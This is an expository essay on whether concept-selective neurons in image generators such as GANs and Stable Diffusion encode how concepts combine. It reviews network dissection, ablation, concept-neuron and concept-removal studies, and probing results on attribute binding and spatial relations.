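# Do concept-selective neurons in image generators encode how concepts are composed?

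## Image generators and the units inside them

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures, either at random or to match a written prompt. It computes each picture in a series of layers, each containing units whose values vary from picture to picture. Some units are active wherever the network is about to draw a particular kind of thing. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found units for trees and units for doors in a generator trained on photographs of churches. Forcing on twenty door units at chosen places made doors appear in walls but not in the sky.

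The generator as a whole therefore follows a rule about where doors belong, but the door units may represent only "door". Later layers may then combine the activations of these units with the surrounding ones to determine whether a door is drawn. Bau and colleagues listed "why can a door not be inserted in the sky?" among the questions that their method could not yet answer. It is also unclear whether concept-selective units encode other kinds of composition, such as which colour goes with which object.

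### From a random vector to a picture

The church generator is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated pictures, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator cannot tell from photographs. Nobody labels the doors or the trees at any stage. After training, the generator makes pictures without the discriminator.

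*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a later paper by the same group (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), gives the generator's dimensions. The input is a vector of 512 random numbers. The first layers turn it into a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 512 values at each. The grid then doubles in width and height in stages, to 8 by 8 at layer four and 16 by 16 at layer five, until it reaches 256 by 256 at layer fourteen, with 32 values at each position. Layer fifteen converts those values into red, green and blue. The door units are in layer four, where each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the final image.

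All these layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer computes the new values at each position from the old values at that position and its close neighbours, and applies the same arithmetic everywhere on the grid. What lies next to a door can therefore affect the door, and each further layer lets more distant things affect it too.

Suppose we cut the generator at layer four. Write $z$ for the random vector, $r$ for all the values at the cut and $x$ for the picture:

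$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r)$$

Here $h$ stands for the layers before the cut and $f$ for the layers after it. Since $f$ receives only $r$, $r$ determines everything visible in the picture, including which doors are in which walls. Bau and colleagues conclude that there is no point in asking whether $r$ contains the information about an object, because it must. The open question is what form that information takes in $r$, and whether a few units carry it or the whole layer does. The argument also holds for arrangements of objects, so the fact that layer four determines the arrangement does not show how its units encode it.

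### From noise to a picture, under a prompt

Most open generators that follow a written prompt are diffusion models, which learn by repairing damaged pictures. Training takes a picture $x$ with its caption $c$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The index $t$ sets the amount of noise. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the caption $c$ and returns an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the clean picture $x$. *Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a formulation in which training reduces the squared error $\lVert \hat{x}(x_t, t, c) - x \rVert^2$, averaged over many pictures and noise levels. Other versions predict the noise, or a velocity that leads from noise to picture.

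To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, feeding the result back into the same network. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 steps in its experiments. A unit in a diffusion model has a value at every position and every step, while a unit in a GAN has one value per position. Coarse structure settles in the early steps and detail in the late ones. Many models strengthen the effect of the prompt through guidance, which means running the network with and without the prompt at each step and pushing the result further in the direction in which the prompt changed it.

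Most of these networks run diffusion on a small grid of values called latents instead of directly on pixels. One half of a separate compressor shrinks a picture to this grid, and the other half expands the finished grid into a picture.

A text encoder, which is itself a network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The encoder may be a large model. The generator Lens, for example, takes its text vectors from a language model with 20 billion parameters (*Lens*, 2026). Such an encoder processes the tokens in context, so the vector for "square" in "a red square" can already contain information about red. In that case, the concepts are partly combined before any image unit becomes active.

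Attention brings the text vectors to the picture. In cross-attention, each image position computes a query vector, and each token of the prompt supplies a key vector and a value vector. The better a query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value reaches the position. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key, the output is

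$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the softmax turns each position's match scores into weights that add up to one. One such set of queries, keys and values is an attention head, and a layer usually has several that work in parallel. In self-attention the keys and values come from the other image positions, so the head moves information across the picture.

Two designs of the denoising network matter for the evidence. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which have a U-Net, a largely convolutional network that shrinks the grid and enlarges it again, with cross-attention layers along the way. A diffusion transformer cuts the grid into patches, keeps the same patches from the first layer to the last, and connects them by attention alone. *TIDE* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image among the models built on the transformer.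 Earlier diffusion transformers mostly kept cross-attention. Most current ones join the text tokens and image patches into one sequence and run attention over all of it, so the image also influences how the text vectors change from layer to layer. A finding about cross-attention in a U-Net may have no exact counterpart in these models.

### What the word "neuron" covers

A neuron, or unit, is one channel of a layer, and it has a value at every position of the layer's grid. Layer four of the church generator, for example, has 512 neurons with 64 values each. The grid of values that one neuron takes for one picture is its feature map. Researchers enlarge the feature map to the size of the picture and overlay it to see where the unit is active, such as where the doors are. The definition also applies to transformers, which pass every patch through a small network called an MLP between attention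 layers. Each hidden channel of the MLP is a neuron with one value per patch.

A parameter, or weight, is a number that training has fixed and that stays the same for every picture. The "concept neurons" of Liu and colleagues are parameters in the layers that compute keys and values in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their concepts are particular subjects, such as one cat known from a handful of photographs. A weight qualifies if slightly shrinking it lowers the model's error on that subject. This difference affects how to read the results, because setting a cat's concept neurons to zero makes the cat appear, whereas Bau and colleagues made trees disappear by setting a GAN's tree units to zero. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) also picks its concept neurons from the key and value weights. It reports that the weights selected for different prompts overlap heavily, so its method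 has to remove these shared "general neurons" to leave the weights specific to a concept.

The word "neuron" has understandably come to be used in several ways. In the simplest networks, a neuron has a single output, so the word is unambiguous. A convolutional layer repeats one computation across the grid, and it is natural to count the repetitions as one neuron. Liu and colleagues borrowed the term "concept neurons" from neuroscience, where it refers to cells in the human temporal lobe that respond to particular people or things. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses "SAE neurons" for the hidden-layer elements of sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks, although these elements are not neurons of the model under study.

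### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers train these auxiliary networks because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Units in GANs can also be hard to label. For one unit in a living-room generator, people who looked at the twenty most strongly activating images wrote "sofa", while an automatic count over 1,000 images gave "ceiling". Bau and colleagues found that the labels differed because sofas dominated the top images while ceilings dominated the rest.

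The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, is superposition. A network can use more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of many neurons, and the combinations overlap. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, consider the evidence for this ample. Superposition is probably not the only cause, though. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each of which calls for a different prediction. If the neuron fires for one input only, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two unrelated inputs, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so responding to unrelated inputs can lower the loss even without superposition. They add that the argument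 depends on the loss language models use and need not hold for squared error, which diffusion models train on, so it is unclear how far it applies to image generators. Cammarata (2026), whom *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* cites, disputes the premise that these neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and argues that many seemingly polysemantic neurons detect one coherent pattern.

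A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the values of all neurons of a layer at one position. In the notation of Yeung and colleagues, the autoencoder computes

$$\mathbf{h} = S(W^{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathbf{x}^{\mathrm{rec}} = W^{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}$ normally has many more entries than $\mathbf{x}$, and the operation $S$ leaves only a few of them nonzero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ so that the reconstruction $\mathbf{x}^{\mathrm{rec}}$ is close to $\mathbf{x}$. Each column of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a learned feature, which is a direction in activation space, the space with one axis per neuron. The matching entry of $\mathbf{h}$ gives the feature's strength at that position. A neuron is the special case of a direction along a single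 axis.

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) compared features learned by an autoencoder with MLP neurons in FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. The autoencoder had 64,000 features, of which at most 64 could be active at one position. A language model described what pictures with the active regions painted blue had in common, then judged from single pictures whether the description fitted. Learned features scored better overall, but a few neurons scored extremely well, and these marked connected areas of the picture with one fixed meaning. Shabalin and colleagues caution that the test may reward features for something as simple as a colour.

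Recent evidence from language models also supports studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as learned features do. This would need to be tested in image generators, but it is a reason to keep studying both neurons and learned features. If no single neuron represents how concepts combine, a direction across many neurons still might.

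### Active before the object exists

Much of the vocabulary for units comes from classifiers, networks that receive a picture and name what is in it. Bau and colleagues found a unit in a scene classifier that responds to airplanes. "Detector" is a fair name for this unit because it responds to an airplane already in the picture. The name doesn't fit a unit that matches lamp shades in a GAN trained to generate kitchens, because that unit takes its value before the picture exists and is part of the computation that produces it. The unit may still be active before every lamp shade appears without contributing to any of them, and only intervening on it can show whether it contributes.

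When a diffusion model generates a picture of a door, after the first few steps the network receives a picture with the door already half formed. A unit may both respond to that half-formed door and help to finish it. Papers often use "detection" for what units in image generators do, though the term is imprecise.

### The question

A neuron might be active where a generator draws doors, and be more closely tied to doors than to anything else. Does its activity, alone or with that of other such neurons, also represent how the door combines with the rest of the scene, or does the combination depend on something else, such as attention heads, the vectors from the text encoder, directions spread over many neurons, or the weights of later layers?

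Suppose a researcher has found one neuron each for red, blue, squares and circles in an image generator. All four may be active both for a red square beside a blue circle and for a blue square beside a red circle. The researcher then can't use a record of which neurons were active to tell the two pictures apart, or to explain why the generator produced the wrong one. If the network encodes the pairing of colours with shapes elsewhere, a catalogue of concept neurons can be complete and correct and still neither explain nor predict the picture.

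## What makes a neuron selective for a concept

A unit is selective for a concept if its activity matches that concept better than it matches others. The activity may match the concept's presence in a picture or the region the concept fills. Bau and colleagues measure selectivity by overlap, using a method called network dissection, which they extended from classifiers to GANs in 2018 and revised in 2020. Liu and colleagues proposed a test for Stable Diffusion that uses the model's error instead of its activity and selects weights instead of units.

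### Dissection step by step

The researcher enlarges a unit's feature map to the size of the picture, interpolating between neighbouring values. A threshold turns the enlarged map into a mask, in which the pixels above the threshold count as active. Next, a segmentation network, which has learned from labelled photographs, marks the pixels of the same generated picture that show a given concept, such as a table. The researcher then divides the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. In the notation of Bau and colleagues, for unit $u$ and concept $c$,

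$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

where $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged feature map, $t_{u,c}$ the threshold, $s_c(x)$ the segmentation mask of picture $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ an average over random vectors, which means over generated pictures.

Take two invented pictures of 100 pixels each, only one of which contains a table:

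| | Active pixels | Table pixels | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 24 |
| Picture 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 22 | 20 | 12 | 30 |

The IoU for "table" is 12/30, or 0.40. The second picture lowers the score because the unit was active there without a table. Suppose the two pictures also contain 18 chair pixels, and the unit is active on 5 of them. The IoU for "chair" is then 5/(22 + 18 − 5), or about 0.14. The researcher repeats this for every concept the segmentation network can mark and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, here "table".

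The two papers set the threshold differently. In 2018, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold for each unit and concept that made the unit's mask most informative about the concept's mask, measured as the mutual information of the two masks divided by their joint entropy on a separate set of pictures. In 2020, they used one threshold per unit, set so that the unit's activity exceeds it at 1% of all positions. This limits how high the score can be. If cabinets filled 20% of all the pixels in a set of kitchens, a unit active only on cabinets could score at most 0.01/0.20, or 0.05. The 2020 paper's IoU cutoff of 4% for naming a unit is therefore stricter than it looks, and scores from the two papers are not comparable.

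### What the units match

Unit 65 in layer three of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, measured over 1,000 pictures. If the unit's active region and the tables were the same size, about half of each would overlap the other. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit is unlikely to be responding to a single pattern of pixels. It is one of 31 units, out of 512 in that layer, that Bau and colleagues found to match tables or parts of tables. They also found 65 sofa units in one layer of a living-room generator.

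Units that match objects are most common in the middle of the generator. In the living-room network, the first layer has almost none, layers four to seven have many, and from layer ten on the units match materials, edges and colours. In layer five of a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues counted 19 units that match whole objects, 41 that match object parts, six that match colours and one that matches a material.

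The segmentation network limits the quality of these labels. To check them, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the active regions of all 512 units in layer four of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave 154 of these units a confident label, which most raters accepted in 149 cases. It gave the other 47 no confident label, sometimes because the segmentation network lacked the concept. One such unit was active on the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures.

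The gap in the vocabulary also matters for composition, because the list of concepts contains objects, parts, materials and colours but no relations between objects. If a unit were active only for doors in walls, dissection would label it "door", and its score would hardly drop because church doors are nearly always in walls. The method therefore can't show whether a unit it matches to doors also represents the wall.

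A unit with a high IoU for a concept's region can also be inactive when the concept appears. Bau and colleagues used unit 314 of the kitchen generator, which matches parts of windows, to predict whether a picture contained a large window. They took 800 generated pictures in which windows filled more than 5% of the image and 800 in which they didn't, and predicted a large window whenever the unit's highest value passed 8.03. The predictions were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the generator also drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so other units can probably produce windows too. A list of active units may therefore not even show which objects are in the picture.

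### Units for parts of objects

Part units are a hard case because they already involve some arrangement. Some match parts with a distinctive look, such as the legs of tall kitchen stools or a person's head. Others match a position within an object. To find these, Bau and colleagues drew a box around each connected object and added its top, bottom, left and right halves to the list of concepts, so a unit can be labeled "left half of a table".

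A label such as "left half of a table" requires activity that is consistently off-centre. Suppose a table covers 20 pixels and a unit is active on six of them. If all six lie in the left half, the IoU is 6/20, or 0.30, for the whole table and 6/10, or 0.60, for the left half. If three lie in each half, the IoU is still 0.30 for the whole table but only 3/13, or about 0.23, for each half. A left-half unit therefore carries information about arrangement, because where it is active, more of the table probably lies to the right.

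This could still come from a local pattern. The left end of a table has an edge with tabletop on one side and floor on the other, and a unit that detects that pattern would match left halves without representing the whole table. We also can't tell from the unit's activity what stands to the right of the table. The greater number of part units in the kitchen generator is weak evidence too, because the segmentation had 1,452 part labels and only 335 object labels. I would count these units as evidence about how parts are arranged within an object, but not about how objects relate to each other.

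### From matching to causing

Bau and colleagues also intervened on the units, to test whether they help to draw what they match. Ablation sets a group of units $U$ to zero and lets the later layers finish the picture, which gives $x_a$. Insertion sets the same units to a high value, which gives $x_i$. In the 2018 paper that value is the units' average activity at places where the generator draws the concept. The average causal effect of $U$ on concept $c$ is

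$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $P$ stands for the places of the intervention. Suppose trees cover 30% of the tested pixels with the units forced on and 6% with them forced off. The effect is then 0.24. Bau and colleagues divide it by the concept's ordinary share of the pixels, so that rare and common concepts are comparable. If trees normally cover 20%, the result is 1.2.

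Objects tend to depend on several units, and there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead of trying them all, Bau and colleagues gave each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to intervene on it. The coefficients started in proportion to the units' IoU, and gradient descent then adjusted them to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large values. The 20 units with the highest coefficients formed the set.

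For the main tree result, Bau and colleagues skipped this search and took the 20 units in layer four of the church generator with the highest IoU for trees. Switching them off removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures, so units that match trees do help to draw them. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator had computed the hidden parts of the building. The later layers may instead fill the gap based on the wall around it.

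In conference rooms, ablating 20 units per object removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects a room must have, such as chairs in a conference room and windows in a bedroom. If so, something outside the ablated units keeps the chairs in place. But the dining-room generator has 31 table units, so the conference-room generator may simply have more chair units than the 20 that were ablated. Ablating larger sets in both kinds of room would help decide between these explanations.

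The average causal effect also doesn't measure how concepts are arranged, because it counts the pixels of one concept and averages them over locations and images. If an intervention moved every tree from the left of the church to the right, the tree area would stay the same and the measured effect would be zero. Testing whether the surroundings matter requires breaking the average down by location, as Bau and colleagues did when they inserted door units.

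### Weights that produce a subject when they are off

The "concept neurons" of Liu and colleagues are weights, so they have no feature map to compare with a segmentation. Liu and colleagues start from three to five photographs of the subject, such as a cat, and name the subject in the prompt with a rare token, $V^*$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ combines the model's error in reconstructing the photographs from noisy versions under the prompt "A $V^*$ cat" with its error on other pictures of cats. The second error term keeps the model from forgetting what cats generally look like.

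Consider a single weight $\theta$, and shrink it slightly to $\alpha\theta$, with $\alpha$ just below 1. The weight changes by $-(1-\alpha)\theta$, so to a first approximation

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}$$

The loss falls exactly when

$$\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} > 0$$

and this is the criterion for a concept neuron. With a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2, for example, shrinking the weight by a tenth lowers the loss by about 0.01. With a gradient of −0.2 it raises the loss by the same amount, and the weight doesn't qualify.

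The approximation holds only for small changes, but Liu and colleagues want to set the weights to zero. So they add up the product at several points as each weight shrinks and require the sum to pass a threshold. In practice, they give every weight a multiplier that starts at 1, train the multipliers by gradient descent on the subject's loss, and zero the weights whose multipliers have fallen far enough. For one subject, this selects about 1.32% of the weights in the attention layers.

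Switching the concept neurons off together makes the cat appear because the procedure selects weights whose removal brings the output closer to the photographs. The cat doesn't need to have been in the training data. Its concept neurons are better understood as a compact edit that teaches the model a new subject, and they don't show which parts of the unedited model it uses to draw a cat.

Liu and colleagues show that the edit is specific. Once the selected weights are set to zero, the subject's outline appears in the attention map of $V^*$, which shows where in the picture that token has influence. Training the selected weights to precise new values gave results close to those from zeroing them, so most of what the model needs to draw the subject lies in which weights are selected.

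### Two subjects in one picture

Sets of neurons for different concepts can also be combined. Liu and colleagues found one set for a cat and one for a wooden pot, switched off both sets, and gave the model a prompt naming the cat and the pot. The picture contained both. They call this additivity and describe it as an "affine semantic structure" in the model's parameters.

They explain it partly by the small overlap between the sets. In the layer they examined, the cat and the pot share 2.42% of the concept neurons. But sets this sparse would overlap little even by chance. Two random sets, each with 1.32% of a layer's weights, would share about 0.7% of their combined total. If that layer is typical, the overlap is small but above chance, so it is only weak evidence that the model represents the two subjects separately.

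Searching for both subjects at once gives a set that shares 53.27% of its weights with the set made by joining the two found separately. Liu and colleagues consider this close, and the overlap is far greater than chance would give, but the best set for the pair is evidently not just the two separate sets combined. The researchers attribute conflicts between joined sets to inaccuracies in the separate searches, and they fine-tune the choice of weights to get better pictures with up to four subjects. Average similarity to the reference photographs still falls from 0.725 for one subject to 0.653 for four, though it stays above that of the competing methods for two or more subjects.

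Additivity does not show that concept neurons encode composition, because a joined set has no order or structure. It only specifies that the cat's weights and the pot's weights are off, so the edited model is the same for "a cat in a pot" and "a pot on a cat". If it draws both correctly, the difference must come from the prompt and from how the remaining weights process it. The examples in the paper fit this reading, since their prompts specify the arrangement with words such as "sitting", "wearing" and "playing".

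The scores don't test arrangement either. Image alignment compares the picture with each subject separately and averages the results. Text alignment compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, minus the subjects' names, so it may be lower when an action is missing, but it can't isolate who is doing what. Additivity is good evidence that several subjects can appear in one picture. It also requires the model to avoid mixing the cat's appearance with the pot's, but the prompt has a separate name for each, which attention can use to keep them distinct.

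### What concept removal has added

Much of the later evidence comes from attempts to remove a concept, such as an artist's style or nudity, from diffusion models. As in the GAN experiments, they do this by switching off part of the model. *ConceptPrune* (2024), an early example, looks for "skilled neurons" in the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It compares activations under prompts with and without the concept, starting from the same noise, and prunes the neurons that stand out.

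Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, apply a similar contrast to single weights, which they also call neurons. For the weight $W_{ij}$ from input channel $j$ to output channel $i$, the score at each denoising step is

$$|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert \cdot |\cos(X_j, Y_i)|$$

where $X_j$ and $Y_i$ are the activations of the two channels. A weight scores highly if it is large, receives a strong input, and has an output that varies in line with that input. Deng and colleagues compute the score under a prompt such as "a golf ball on the table" and again under "a table". They keep the weights whose average score rises by more than its usual variation under the second prompt, and favour those that respond over many denoising steps.

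They find that pruning every weight in the combined set for several concepts severely damages the pictures. Some of these weights respond to most or all of the target concepts, so their method spares these "concept-agnostic" weights and prunes less than 0.3% of the model. This finding qualifies the additivity that Liu and colleagues reported, although the two edits have opposite aims. It also agrees with the overlap that *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* found between weights selected for different prompts.

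Another weakness of the contrast is that "a golf ball on the table" differs from "a table" by both an object and a relation, so a weight that helps place things on tables could be mistaken for a golf-ball weight. Comparing "a golf ball on the table" with "a golf ball beside the table" would change only the relation.

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, tested whether the neurons selected for a concept are necessary for it and exclusive to it. They defined a concept neuron as a parameter in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that strongly affects the CLIP score, a measure of how well a picture matches a text. The parameter's gradient had to be more than two standard deviations above the mean. They identified 23 concept neurons for "Van Gogh", and deactivating these removed the style but also harmed unrelated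 pictures, such as one of a realistic man. They identified 14 for "Dog", and the model still drew dogs with all of them deactivated.

The neurons selected for Van Gogh were not exclusive to him, and the model could still generate dogs without the neurons selected for dogs. Mansi and colleagues conclude that information about a concrete object is spread across the network. Which neurons are selected also depends partly on the method. In one comparison, raising the cutoff from one to three standard deviations reduced the number of neurons from 34 to 7. The set also changes during fine-tuning, so the researchers select it again after every step.

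*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a small experiment on the cross-attention matrices, in which a "neuron" is a vector of weights. Halving all the weights had a negligible effect on pictures of a cat, but a small rotation of the vectors clearly changed the cat. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result, because zeroing selected weights also rotates a vector. For example, halving (3, 4) gives (1.5, 2), which points the same way, but zeroing the first entry gives (0, 4), which is about 37 degrees off. The experiment suggests that Liu and colleagues' edit works by changing the directions of the weight vectors rather than their size. If so, the individual weights may mean little apart from the others in the same vector.

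*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) argues that locating concepts by neuron is fundamentally limited because many neurons are polysemantic, and it uses learned features instead. This argument and the dog result make it doubtful that a small set of neurons or weights holds everything a diffusion model has learned about a concept. Small sets can still have large effects, as the removal of the Van Gogh style shows.

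In the experiment closest to composition, Mansi and colleagues fine-tuned the model to stop drawing "Boy holding a Gun" while still drawing boys and guns. In their test with a single combination, the CLIP score for the target fell from 31.32 to 19.34, while the score for other prompts fell only from 31.32 to 30.43. So what the model needs to draw the combination is at least partly separable from what it needs to draw each concept alone. But the edit may have suppressed boys and guns appearing together rather than the relation "holding", and high scores for "Boy" and "Gun" on their own are consistent with either explanation. Testing the edited model with a prompt for a boy standing next to a gun on a table would help distinguish the two.

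## What it would mean to encode composition

Mansi and colleagues' experiment with "Boy holding a Gun" did not establish whether the edit suppressed the relation (holding) or the pairing (a boy with a gun). These are different ways for concepts to combine, and a network could encode one without the other. "Encode" is also ambiguous, so almost any layer of a generator encodes how concepts combine in the weakest sense of the word, but showing that a layer does so in the strongest sense requires an intervention.

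### Four ways for concepts to go together

Co-presence means that several concepts appear in one picture, such as a cat and a dog rather than a cat alone. The additivity that Liu and colleagues reported for concept neurons concerns co-presence.

Attribute binding is about which attribute belongs to which object. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colors and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle, so their co-presence is the same and only the binding differs. Two such pictures form a swapped pair.

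A spatial relation is the position of one object relative to another. If the red square starts to the left of the blue circle and the two trade places, each keeps its colour, so the binding stays the same. The spatial relation changes, because the square is now to the right of the circle.

Contextual fit is about which objects may appear in which surroundings. A door surrounded by wall and a door surrounded by sky have the same spatial relation to their surroundings, but only the door in the wall belongs in a photograph of a church. Conversely, placing a cat to the left or right of a dog changes their spatial relation, but both arrangements fit.

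A list of the concepts in a picture can leave most of its composition unspecified. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, made pictures that each contained 18 coloured shapes, using eight colours and eight kinds of shape. In their test pictures, specifying which coloured shapes are present takes 39.9 bits of information on average, while specifying only which colours and which shapes are present takes 7.0. Someone who knew only which colours and which shapes were in a picture would therefore lack 32.9 bits on average, more than four fifths of the total.

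### Layout, instruction and rule

Suppose the prompt is "a cat to the left of a dog" and the generator draws the dog on the left. The layout, which is where things are in this one picture, doesn't match the instruction. The general rule that the generator has learned about cats and dogs presumably permits both arrangements.

Mistakes like this one help researchers tell whether a unit encodes the instruction or the layout. When the picture doesn't match the prompt, a unit whose activity follows the prompt encodes the instruction, and one whose activity follows the picture encodes the layout. When the picture does match the prompt, recordings alone can't separate the two. The church GAN has no prompt, so its units can encode a layout but not an instruction.

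A rule about composition covers every picture the generator could make, so the natural place for it is the weights. Bau and colleagues suggest that later layers suppress doors inserted in the sky, in which case the rule is in those layers' weights. A unit's activity could still reflect the rule, for example if the unit were active wherever a door would be permissible, whether or not the picture has one there. Door units that are active only in walls don't meet this description, because units that only tracked doors would show the same pattern if all the doors happened to be in walls.

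### Three strengths of "encode"

In the weakest sense, a layer encodes a property if any computation can recover it from the layer's activations. In a stronger sense, a simple probe can recover it. The probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the strongest sense, the network uses the property, so changing the activations that represent "cat on the left" to those that represent "cat on the right" should move the cat in the finished picture.

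Philosophers have asked for something similar. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria, one of which is that the system uses the information its activations carry about a property to perform its task. Harding also requires that the activations could misrepresent the property, a requirement that the 2025 paper drops. Image generators can meet it anyway, because door units forced on in the sky indicate a door that does not appear in the finished picture.

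How much information a probe can recover depends heavily on the kind of probe and on which activations it receives. Huang and colleagues tested this on DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that processes images but does not generate them. The model produces one vector summarizing the whole image and one for each position.

| Activations | Probe | Information about which coloured shapes are present (of 39.9 bits) |
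|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 5.7 |
| Summary vector | Quadratic (may multiply pairs of entries) | 17.9 |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 19.4 |
| All positions | Attention with a quadratic readout | 36.8 |

The linear probe mostly recovered which colours and shapes were present. After Huang and colleagues subtracted that information, 0.3 bits remained, less than 1% of the further information needed to tell which colour goes with which shape. A researcher using only this probe would conclude that the model hardly encodes binding, but the attention probe recovered 94% of the same information. Huang and colleagues add that their probes measure what can be decoded, which the model may not use.

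A generator can also use a property that no linear probe can detect, because its later layers are not linear. A negative result from a simple probe is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

### Why recovery alone proves little

By Bau and colleagues' argument, a GAN layer that determines the whole picture also determines how its objects are arranged. If $g(x)$ is any visible property of the picture $x = f(r)$, such as "the cat is left of the dog", then

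$$g(x) = g(f(r))$$

which is a function of $r$. The procedure for recovering the property is to run the rest of the generator and look at the picture. The argument works just as well for the random vector $z$ at the start. Those random numbers determine the position of every door, although nobody would say that the generator has represented a door at that point.

Research on language models has run into the same difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem that "information can only be lost by processing data". The vectors a language model computes from a sentence therefore can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that under mild conditions they contain exactly as much, which leaves it unclear what a probe is supposed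 to discover. An image generator instead computes the picture from its layers, so each layer contains at least as much information about the picture's visible properties as the picture does.

The Bayesian paper addresses this by measuring how easily a learner with limited data can extract a property. Processing can make a property easier to extract, so information about doors could be more accessible in a middle layer of a GAN than in $z$. This would fit the concentration of object units in the middle layers.

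### Where the argument weakens for diffusion models

The argument needs a layer that everything passes through. A U-Net doesn't have one in the middle, because skip connections carry values from its first half directly to its second half, around the narrow middle layers. If $s$ stands for the skipped values, the estimate at one step is

$$\hat{x} = f(r, s, t, c)$$

with $t$ for the noise level and $c$ for the prompt. Something visible in the estimate may come from $s$ and be missing from $r$.

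Two studies give different impressions of what the skip connections carry. *FreeU* (2023) reports that they mainly carry high-frequency information, meaning fine detail, and that strengthening or weakening them barely affects picture quality. This suggests that the arrangement of objects passes through the middle of the network. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025) describes experiments in Stable Diffusion that replaced one picture's skipped values with another's over a range of denoising steps. When the values in one group of connections were replaced, a picture of a zebra kept its stripes and colour scheme but took on the silhouette of an elephant and the savannah behind it.

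The results are compatible, because weakening a signal leaves its pattern intact, whereas replacing it supplies a different pattern. The replacement experiment is better evidence about what the signal contains, and it indicates that skip connections can carry spatial structure. It also shows that testing parts one at a time can mislead, because one connection in the group changed very little on its own but determined the picture's structure together with its neighbour. A researcher who finds no trace of the arrangement in the middle of a U-Net therefore can't conclude that the network lacks it.

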